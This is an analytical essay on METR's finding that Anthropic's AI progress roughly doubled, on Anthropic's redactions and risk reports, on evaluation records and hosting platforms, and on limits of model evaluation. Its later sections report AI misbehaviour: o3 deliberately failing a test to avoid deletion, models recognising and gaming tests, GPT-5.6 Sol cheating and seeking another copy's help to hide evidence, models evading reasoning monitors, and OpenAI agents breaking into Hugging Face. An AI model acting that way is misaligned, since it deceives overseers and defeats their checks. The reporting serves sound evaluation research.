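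The newer internal models make it much less plausible that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue for this more reassuring explanation. Anthropic's own figures gave it some support. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend, but Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it, which is within the margin of error. Testing through a public API could not have provided the evidence against a single jump, because the models that mattered most were not available to test.

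The 1.9 figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval assumes that METR's method is right. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make later progress look faster, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, a good part of the measured acceleration is an artefact. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, but the estimate that it is close to double depends heavily on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently.

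### METR's overall estimate and AI's share of it

METR concludes overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff reached this range by judgement, weighing the index together with interviews, surveys and non-public evidence. METR discloses that the team disagreed, though most of those who worked on the project accept the estimate.

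They had reasons to expect a smaller effect. Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and AI progress has depended heavily on increasing computing power. For progress to speed up anyway, something has to grow a lot. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, because it could check Anthropic's figures.

METR then guessed that AI caused a majority of the remaining acceleration, perhaps about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress has doubled, AI adds 0.8 times the old rate and everything else adds 0.2. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution falls to about 0.24, and if it is three times as fast, it rises to 1.6. AI's contribution is therefore much less certain than the single figure of 80% implies, even if the 80% is correct. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part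 in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff gave far higher numbers in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

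That gap can be large. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged, the project takes about 54% of its original time, an overall speed-up of only about 1.8 times. The polls could therefore be consistent with METR's estimate whether they are roughly right or badly wrong about individual tasks, so they add little evidence.

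The interviews were more useful because METR could ask how people worked. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and much less by working entirely on its own. METR saw some signs that this would soon change. It also looked for anything likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and found no significant obstacle. METR isn't confident in this finding because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. These changes are a good argument for long assessments, since an evaluator who had left after three weeks might have published one of the earlier views.

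All of METR's conclusions apply to "well-specified tasks", which software or another model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own finding that AI progress has accelerated. But METR might also be underestimating the change, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

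### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

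| Subject | What METR could publish | What Anthropic removed or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of progress | The 1.9 estimate, its interval and METR's overall judgement | More detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| Causes | AI's rough share, and that compute growth was not the cause | Exactly what is driving the speed-up |
| Obstacles to further progress | That METR saw no significant ones | The analysis behind this conclusion |
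| METR's access | A summary of the data it received | The detailed description |

The second and third rows matter most. Readers can examine the argument for 1.9 and disagree with it. But whether progress will speed up further is the question with the most serious consequences, and there they have to trust METR's statement that it looked for obstacles and found none. METR accepts that its report does not make the evidence transparent, and writes that, given the stakes, the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

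thezvi takes the redactions to mean that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That is possible, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Readers shouldn't assume that the missing pages would settle the matter in either direction.

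Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR is worried about. He thinks Anthropic made the right decision, although the company is still weighing it.

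The roadmap argument is a good reason to withhold methods. If a way of using AI agents has made research much faster, publishing it would help every competitor. The argument is a weaker reason to withhold the size of the speedup. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration. Some of those estimates may reveal where the gains came from, but a competitor would learn little from an overall figure beyond what METR has already published.

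Anthropic also had a financial interest in the text, since it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. It is hard to say how this would influence the company, because evidence of fast progress might both attract investors and alarm regulators. The more basic problem is that Anthropic decided what to remove despite this interest, and METR could only disclose the result.

A better arrangement would let someone else read all 100 pages. thezvi repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Less confrontationally, CAISI or a second evaluator could read the full report in confidence and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Either option would avoid publishing a roadmap, and the public would no longer depend on a single organisation's judgement.

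### The August risk report

Access to Anthropic's data also let METR compare the public version of the company's risk report with a private one. Anthropic published the report on 14 August, and it covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

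Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

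The public wording was defensible as a statement of Anthropic's best guess but still misleading, because a reader would probably have imagined an acceleration well short of double. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". An evaluator with only the public version could have criticised the argument but not found this discrepancy.

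The factor of two matters because it appears in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from more computing power or other resources.

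METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible, since an early warning is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February. In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. The November study seems to support that objection, since most of the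 speed-up came from AI working as an assistant.

METR didn't publish its review of the August risk report until 5 November, 12 weeks after the report came out. By then Anthropic had finished training Models 3 and 4. A finding that the July models posed little risk doesn't cover these newer models. Evaluators and developers could reduce this problem by agreeing to have the evaluator review a draft, so that the review and the report come out together.

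Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold since July is still in dispute. Anthropic stated in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's study as showing that Anthropic already has. She works for METR but took no part in the study, had not seen the unredacted version, and was giving her own opinion.

The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so more measurement is unlikely to settle whether the true figure is just above or just below two. Anthropic would do better to treat the threshold as crossed once crossing it is plausible, which was METR's view of the July models. Otherwise a company can keep reporting that it is just below the threshold while its models continue to improve.

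McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". It is meant to cover the speed of progress inside the company, Anthropic's position under its scaling policy, and new steps on safety and security. McCandlish is also the company's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV, so the analysis should carry some authority on whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed the threshold. The analysis would add much to METR's study only if it included some of the evidence on obstacles to further progress that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

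## What model-hosting platforms can contribute

METR saw a lot of Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic's redactions prevent other researchers from repeating METR's analysis. Model-hosting platforms store, distribute or run models that other organisations made. Unlike METR, they see little of how a developer works, but they can help many people examine a model and check one another's results.

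### What each kind of platform can see

Hugging Face is the best-known platform for open-weight models. It can inspect the files and documentation that developers upload and count downloads, but it can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. It also has no training records unless the developer uploads them, and nobody can read the training data from the weights.

A few developers upload much more. The research institute Ai2 publishes training data and checkpoints along with its finished models, so outsiders can study how a model changed during training. These files take up a lot of space, and Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling the institute's storage to nearly two petabytes and lifting the usual limits on download speed.

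Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud also serve closed models, whose weights customers never receive. The cloud company runs the hardware, so it can tell which accounts use a model and how heavily. Its contracts and any technical barriers determine whether it can read customers' prompts or examine the weights. Serving a model doesn't give the cloud company access to the training data, the developer's internal test results or the models that only the developer's staff use.

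If a developer also trains models on a cloud company's hardware, the company's billing records could help an auditor check the developer's claim about how much computing power it used. The records would be incomplete if the developer also trained elsewhere, and the cloud company would probably need the developer's consent to share them. Google has full training records for Gemini, but only because it developed the model, so it can't act as a neutral host for it.

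### Weights that anyone can inspect

With open weights, a researcher can read a model's activations, fine-tune it and publish the results without the developer's approval. The developer also can't punish a harsh report by withholding the model next time, as it can under any voluntary evaluation contract.

Hugging Face benefited from this after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. According to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*, the company then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model whose licence allows almost any use. Attackers can use the model just as freely, and nobody can recall the weights if a researcher later finds a dangerous ability.

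The main obstacle is that developers decide which models to release. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published open-weight models, but the best-known American models, including Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, are closed. Large models also need expensive hardware, so the right to inspect one is of limited use to a university group that can't run it.

### Recording results that others can rerun

Two evaluators can give the same model the same test and report very different scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B include 63.7 and 48.8. The evaluators used different harnesses, the programs that put questions to a model and grade its answers. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says gaps of up to 20 percentage points between nominally identical tests are not uncommon.

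UK AISI and the EvalEval Coalition have each built part of a solution. UK AISI created Inspect, a free framework for writing and running evaluations, which AISI says now has more than 240 internal and external contributors. A companion collection, inspect_evals, holds ready-made tests that need continual maintenance. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) conclude from running the collection, in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository*, that this maintenance takes statistical rigour and community coordination beyond ordinary software work.

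The EvalEval Coalition describes itself as a group of researchers hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the nonprofit EleutherAI. In February 2026 it launched Every Eval Ever, a common format and public database for evaluation results. An evaluator can run a test in Inspect and use a converter to put the log into the common format. Software then checks that the required fields are present and valid before the record enters the database on Hugging Face. Contributors can't alter accepted records, so they have to publish any correction or retraction.

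Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe five groups of fields:

| Fields | What they record | What they can help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test, their relationship to the developer, and whether the score comes from a run or a publication | A developer's score that is higher than an outsider's |
| Model | The model's name, and the service or software that ran it | Different answers from the same weights on different services |
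| Settings | Temperature (how random the output is), number of samples, and where answers stop | Scores that vary by chance, or answers cut short |
| Results | The measure, its range, its uncertainty, and whether a lower score is better | A 0.31 that is good on a test of toxicity and poor on a test of coding |
| Individual answers (optional) | Prompts, replies, correct answers, and any use of tools | Different questions, or empty replies that scored zero |

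The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore*, for example, includes a record of a test that the organisation Arcadia Impact ran on a version of xAI's Grok 2. The model's accuracy was about 3.8% on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. The record marks Arcadia Impact as a third party and gives the exact version of the Inspect software, 0.3.87, so someone who gets a different score can start by checking whether the software has changed.

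**Perplexity** is a good example of how one word can hide two measures. It describes how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. The formula is

exp(*L* / *N*)

where *L* is the model's total prediction error over the text and *N* is the text's length. Some programs count length in tokens and others in words. In a comparison by Batzner and colleagues, Meta's Llama-2-7B scored 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word with the same total error. The two figures are consistent if the text has about 1.28 tokens per word, since ln 8.79 / ln 5.47 ≈ 1.28.

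Researchers often use perplexity to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. If they compared a compressed model's perplexity per word with the original's published perplexity per token, they could report serious damage when there was none. The record prevents this mistake because it includes how the program calculated perplexity.

Reruns of older tests turned up less obvious problems. Batzner and colleagues repeated 14 tests on three models and compared each answer with the official results from HELM, Stanford's evaluation framework. On one test, the official run and the rerun used different questions because a change in the data software had altered the order of the rows. On another, the official replies from a model called Pythia were empty and scored zero, while the new replies were poor but not empty. On a test of factual knowledge, the answers matched about 92% of the time,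 and random variation in the model's answers could explain the remaining differences.

An average score would have hidden all three causes. But some differences remained unexplained because some records lacked details of how the original evaluators had run the model.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. On one benchmark, two scaffolds reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4, but one cost less and was faster on average. On another, switching the scaffold from CORE-Agent to Claude Code lowered the cost for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but raised accuracy for one and reduced it for the other. A reader who saw only the model's name and score could easily credit the model with a gain that came from the scaffold.

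### Blank fields and hidden scores

By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Most records are far from complete. The service that ran the model is missing or marked unknown in 98% of results. Large collections with poor records dominate that figure, but even when every format counts equally, an average of only 27% of results name the service and 23% give the temperature setting.

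The coalition deliberately accepts partial records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. This is sensible for building a database, but it means that a record in the common format may not contain enough information for others to rerun the evaluation. A developer or regulator commissioning an evaluation should require the evaluator to record the settings and the service used, which takes almost no effort during the test and may be impossible afterwards.

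Hugging Face started a related service, Community Evals, in February 2026, the same month Every Eval Ever began. Any user can propose a score for a model, with a link to the paper or log behind it, and the score appears on the model's page. The system records who made each change and when. However, InfoQ (2026) reports that the model's author can close a proposal or hide a result. An author should be able to contest a bad test, but a page that showed only the scores its author liked would serve as advertising for the model. Hugging Face could fix this by leaving disputed scores visible with the author's objection beside them.

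Public records also suit some tests better than others. An evaluator can't publish detailed questions about making a biological weapon, and a developer could train a model to pass any test whose questions are public. The common format allows a record without individual answers, but then outsiders have to trust the score. For the most dangerous abilities, a second evaluator with its own confidential access would be a better check than a public database.

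### Computing power and isolated tests

Rerunning a test can be expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding agent tests, repeated runs and failed attempts. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several of the agents on ExploitBench, a benchmark for hacking skills, cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits. Building and maintaining the test environment costs extra.

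A platform could cover some of these costs by contributing computing power it already owns. Hugging Face's extra storage for Ai2 is a small precedent, though storing a model is much cheaper than running thousands of agent tests on it. No shared fund gives evaluators computing power from the large cloud companies. If a cloud company offered credits, an independent board should allocate them, as with money from a levy.

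The software for isolated tests is further along. UK AISI's free Engineering Playbook covers the whole infrastructure of an evaluation in five layers (Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale). A platform could offer a ready-made environment based on it, with no internet access by default, so small groups wouldn't have to build their own. Given the break-ins during Irregular's tests, though, someone outside the platform would still need to check the isolation each time.

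A platform could also keep an evaluator's questions secret from the model's developer. Evaluators who test a closed model through its developer's API normally hand over their questions in readable form. In 2026 AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google never saw. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that the method relied on hardware attestation, in which a processor produces a signed record of the code it is running. Each side could inspect that code without seeing the other's secrets, and Google could redact only agreed parts of the code.

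This is the most promising role for the large cloud companies, because they already run closed models on hardware they control. The Gemini pilot still required some trust in Google, and a separate cloud company might serve as the trusted party for other developers. That company would not be disinterested, though, since Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic and Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI.

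In July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face breach, Nvidia founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share tools for AI safety and cyber defence. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists Amazon and Hugging Face among the members, and Microsoft is also a member. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members in October. The alliance may produce useful tools for testing open models, but it can't give anyone access to a closed model whose developer hasn't joined.

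Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, responded to criticism that the alliance was only symbolic and that rivals would share little. He conceded that market pressures would affect what companies shared and that success depended on the participants. He also pointed out that the alliance has more than 100 members. That is weak evidence, because joining requires little of a company. A better measure would be how many of the tools evaluators use.

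### Restricted models for vetted researchers

Some models are too risky to release to everyone but would still benefit from outside study. Hugging Face already lets developers "gate" a model, requiring users to share their contact details and, if the developer chooses, wait for approval before downloading it. This is a weak barrier for a dangerous model, because an approved user can copy the weights and share them, as the LLaMA leak showed.

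It would be safer for the platform to keep the weights on its own servers and let approved researchers run and fine-tune a separate copy there. A developer could then give many universities access without negotiating with each one. The platform would need staff to vet applicants and rules to stop developers from rejecting their critics. Developers would also have to trust the platform with their weights, and Hugging Face would have to show that it had fixed whatever let the agents in.

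Even then, researchers would see only what the developer had uploaded, which might not include any training records.

### Hugging Face as an evaluator

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Hugging Face among several organisations with which Anthropic was in "early discussions" in October. The two companies have not announced an agreement. OpenAI's first four assessors, which thezvi lists, do not include a hosting platform. For now, Hugging Face is only a possible embedded evaluator.

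Its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, argued at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference that trust in an evaluation depends largely on whether other people can reproduce the result and have enough access to the model to try, according to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*. She sees open weights as one way to provide that access. Solaiman also co-wrote *Every Eval Ever*, so she has a professional stake in this view. But the project's examples support her on test scores, since nobody could have found the empty Pythia replies without the individual answers.

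They also suggest that weights alone are not enough, because runs of the same model gave different results when the questions or software changed. Solaiman makes a similar point about agents. She says a weaker model with a better harness can easily beat a frontier model, and that the field has fewer tests for harnesses than for models.

Her argument is much less helpful for closed models. An evaluator who can inspect gpt-oss completely learns very little about GPT-6 Astra, even though OpenAI made both, because the two could differ in training data, safeguards and hidden abilities. The method can still carry over. For example, a developer could let evaluators try the technique behind Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors on a closed model, though the evaluators would need to retest it there before relying on it.

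Reproducibility is also the wrong standard for some of the most important questions. Nobody can rerun the week in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a similar experiment might turn out differently. To learn what happened inside a company, investigators need records and interviews, which repeated tests cannot replace.

Solaiman said that evaluators' qualifications also need much more standardisation, because being good at one kind of evaluation doesn't make someone good at another. Hugging Face's work on hosting and recording results makes it a strong candidate to check a developer's benchmark scores or the way the developer reports them, but it is not much evidence that Hugging Face could investigate a training run for signs of deception.

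### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for roughly $13 billion (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Nvidia sells frontier developers many of the chips they use to train and run models. It also has a financial interest in at least one developer that Hugging Face might evaluate, since Anthropic announced in November 2025 that Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in the company.

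Under Anthropic's own conditions, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Hugging Face might satisfy a literal reading if only its parent held the shares. But that reading would make the condition worthless, because a parent can set its subsidiary's budget and replace its managers. Nvidia's chip sales would also be hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against "other significant commercial business" between evaluators and developers.

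The bias could run in either direction. A finding that made Anthropic pause a large training run might cost Nvidia sales, which gives Hugging Face a reason to be lenient. But Nvidia also campaigns for open models, and its alliance argues that governments shouldn't treat them as liabilities. A damning report could help that campaign if it were about a closed model and hurt it if it were about an open one. Evaluating OpenAI poses a further problem, because Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's agents.

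Nvidia has so far promised to keep Hugging Face open, according to The Next Web. That addresses the fear that Nvidia would favour its own chips or shut out competitors' models, but not the conflict of interest over evaluation, since an open platform can still evaluate its owner's customers leniently. Moving the alliance to the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs it, reduces Nvidia's control over shared tools but doesn't change who owns Hugging Face.

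If the talks with Anthropic lead to an agreement, the safest role for Hugging Face would be work that others can check, such as rerunning published tests or hosting records of them. It should leave judgements about whether a model is safe to an evaluator without Nvidia's interests. The EvalEval Coalition could also keep a full copy of its database at the University of Edinburgh, so that a policy change at Nvidia couldn't cut off researchers' access to the records.

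## What evaluators can miss even with full access

An evaluator's report can be wrong even if the developer chooses an evaluator without Nvidia's conflicts of interest, gives it everything it asks for and removes nothing from the report. The model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and the test may be too easy. The developer may also be using a different model by the time anyone reads the result.

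### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task was an obvious trap. A model with this ability could behave well in the alignment tests and still do its best in the capability tests, so a strong capability score doesn't show that the model's good behaviour was genuine.

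O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that knows it is being tested may underperform on purpose in a capability test, or act more cooperatively in an alignment test than it would in use. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then deliberately gave enough wrong answers to fail.

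Apollo ran a similar test on GPT-5.5 in 2026, with a more ambiguous result. The model had reason to think that a high score might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove the ability through further training. It scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task, so it didn't appear to sandbag. But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that it was being tested. The incentive to sandbag probably caused this awareness, so the result is weak evidence about what GPT-5.5 would do if it believed the threat.

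Models seem to behave differently when they think they are being tested. When researchers removed o3's speculation about being tested, its rate of covert action nearly doubled. Apollo Research reports that inserting such speculation reduced the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test of o3 could have made the problem look about half as common as it was. Evaluators can't apply the same correction to other models, because the size of the effect probably depends on the model and the test.

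Evaluators will underestimate how often a model is aware of being tested if they count only the times it says so. In UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to O'Brien. Its predecessor correctly identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

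The best available remedy is to measure behaviour twice, once normally and once with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed, and publish both rates. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by altering the models' activations, and some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Evaluators also need to check that the alteration didn't just make the model worse at everything. For suspected sandbagging, fine-tuning still works better.

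### Weak elicitation

Even a model that isn't hiding anything may score far below its real ability if evaluators don't draw that ability out, a process called elicitation. On long tasks, scores depend heavily on the scaffold around the model, which OpenAI calls the "harness". OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated hacking exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier parts of a long session while keeping the relevant details. An evaluator whose scaffold lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

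Evaluators can also underestimate a model's capabilities if they give it too small a token budget. When UK AISI raised the limit in a hacking exercise from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. A score is only a lower bound on what the model can do if performance is still rising at the limit, and OpenAI recommends that evaluators label it as one.

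OpenAI also wants reports to include the expected cost of a success, where evaluators can measure it. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, that cost is *c*/*p*. Even an attack that works only 2% of the time, at $50 an attempt, costs an attacker only about $2,500 per success. This assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, which is usually easy in hacking and much harder in biology.

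The right scaffold depends on the claim:

- To estimate the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest scaffold and budget that a capable user would.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use the same scaffold or a fixed set of them.
- To test safeguards, they should match the resources of the attacker they have in mind.

A test designed to compare two models fairly can underestimate both, so its scores are a poor basis for deciding that either lacks a dangerous ability. If a report gives a score without the token budget, or calls it a "ceiling" when more tokens were still helping, the model could score much higher with a larger budget. Evaluators can largely avoid this problem by testing at several budgets and publishing the score at each.

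OpenAI asks outsiders to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its own coding agent. This is a sensible minimum, since many users work that way, but attackers will build their own tools. OpenAI's guidance leaves open how scaffolds affect tests for misalignment. A scaffold that lets a model work longer may also change how it misbehaves.

### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol estimates

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time that a skilled person would need. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success is

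1 / (1 + exp(*b*(ln *t* − ln *H*)))

where *t* is the human time for a task, *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *H*, the chance is 50%.

To estimate *H* well, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. But only 31 of the 228 tasks in its current suite, introduced in January (METR, 2026), take a person eight hours or more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that the best models early in the year could already reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

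A few disputed runs on the longest tasks can greatly change the estimated horizon. For example, suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 70% of ten-hour tasks. A curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 370 hours. If the model had completed 65% of the ten-hour tasks instead, the horizon would be about 64 hours.

In June 2026, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model found hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

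| How METR scores the cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; far beyond the reliable range |

Each way of handling runs in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting such a run as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving these runs out left METR without data on several informative long tasks.

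The choice affects how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is probably right, but it relies more on the developer's evidence than a reader of an independent evaluation might expect.

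Cheating can also go unnoticed at first. Human reviewers disqualified some of GPT-5.4's successes, which reduced its estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. If evaluators give a single score and no count of disqualified runs, readers can't tell whether anyone checked for cheating. Evaluators should publish the result under each reasonable scoring rule, as METR did, then repair the faulty tasks and run them again. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators should publish the wording where they safely can.

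### METR's November update

On 20 November METR published new measurements of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as tasks that are more open-ended.

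Longer tasks give models more room to fail, but measuring how long people need for them is expensive. The old suite already had this weakness. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Readers can therefore trust the trend more than the figure for any one model.

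Even the trend in time horizons needs careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The open-ended tasks test judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human graders are harder to fool than scoring software, so these tasks are a useful addition. But a test on which every model scores zero can't show gradual improvement, and the result depends on what METR's staff consider useful.

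Tests with automatic scoring can also overstate a model's usefulness. METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed SWE-bench Verified, a common programming test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam concludes from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons badly exaggerate what models can do at work.

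He is right about most office and research work, which depends on context that METR's tasks deliberately leave out. His point is less reassuring for hacking, where an attacker often has a clear goal and can check at once whether an attempt has worked. Before relying on a horizon, a reader should ask how closely the danger in question resembles METR's tasks.

### Reasoning that shows less

Evaluators rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, and METR and Apollo have used it in their work on OpenAI's models since GPT-5. But a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its answer, and the most capable models can do more reasoning without writing anything.

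*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the test had few tasks left that were too hard for Astra. But the same researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, so the ability developed much sooner than they expected.

Models may also gain more control over what they write in their reasoning. METR reports that after a small amount of training in following instructions about their reasoning, four models complied with such instructions on unfamiliar tasks 8.8% of the time, up from 2.9%. That rate is still low, but OpenAI's own tests are more concerning. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the November system card, in which OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning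 in some tests.

A clean record is becoming weaker evidence that a model behaves well, though an incriminating passage is still strong evidence that it doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI reported incidents in which it tried to get another copy of a model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents. It might become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

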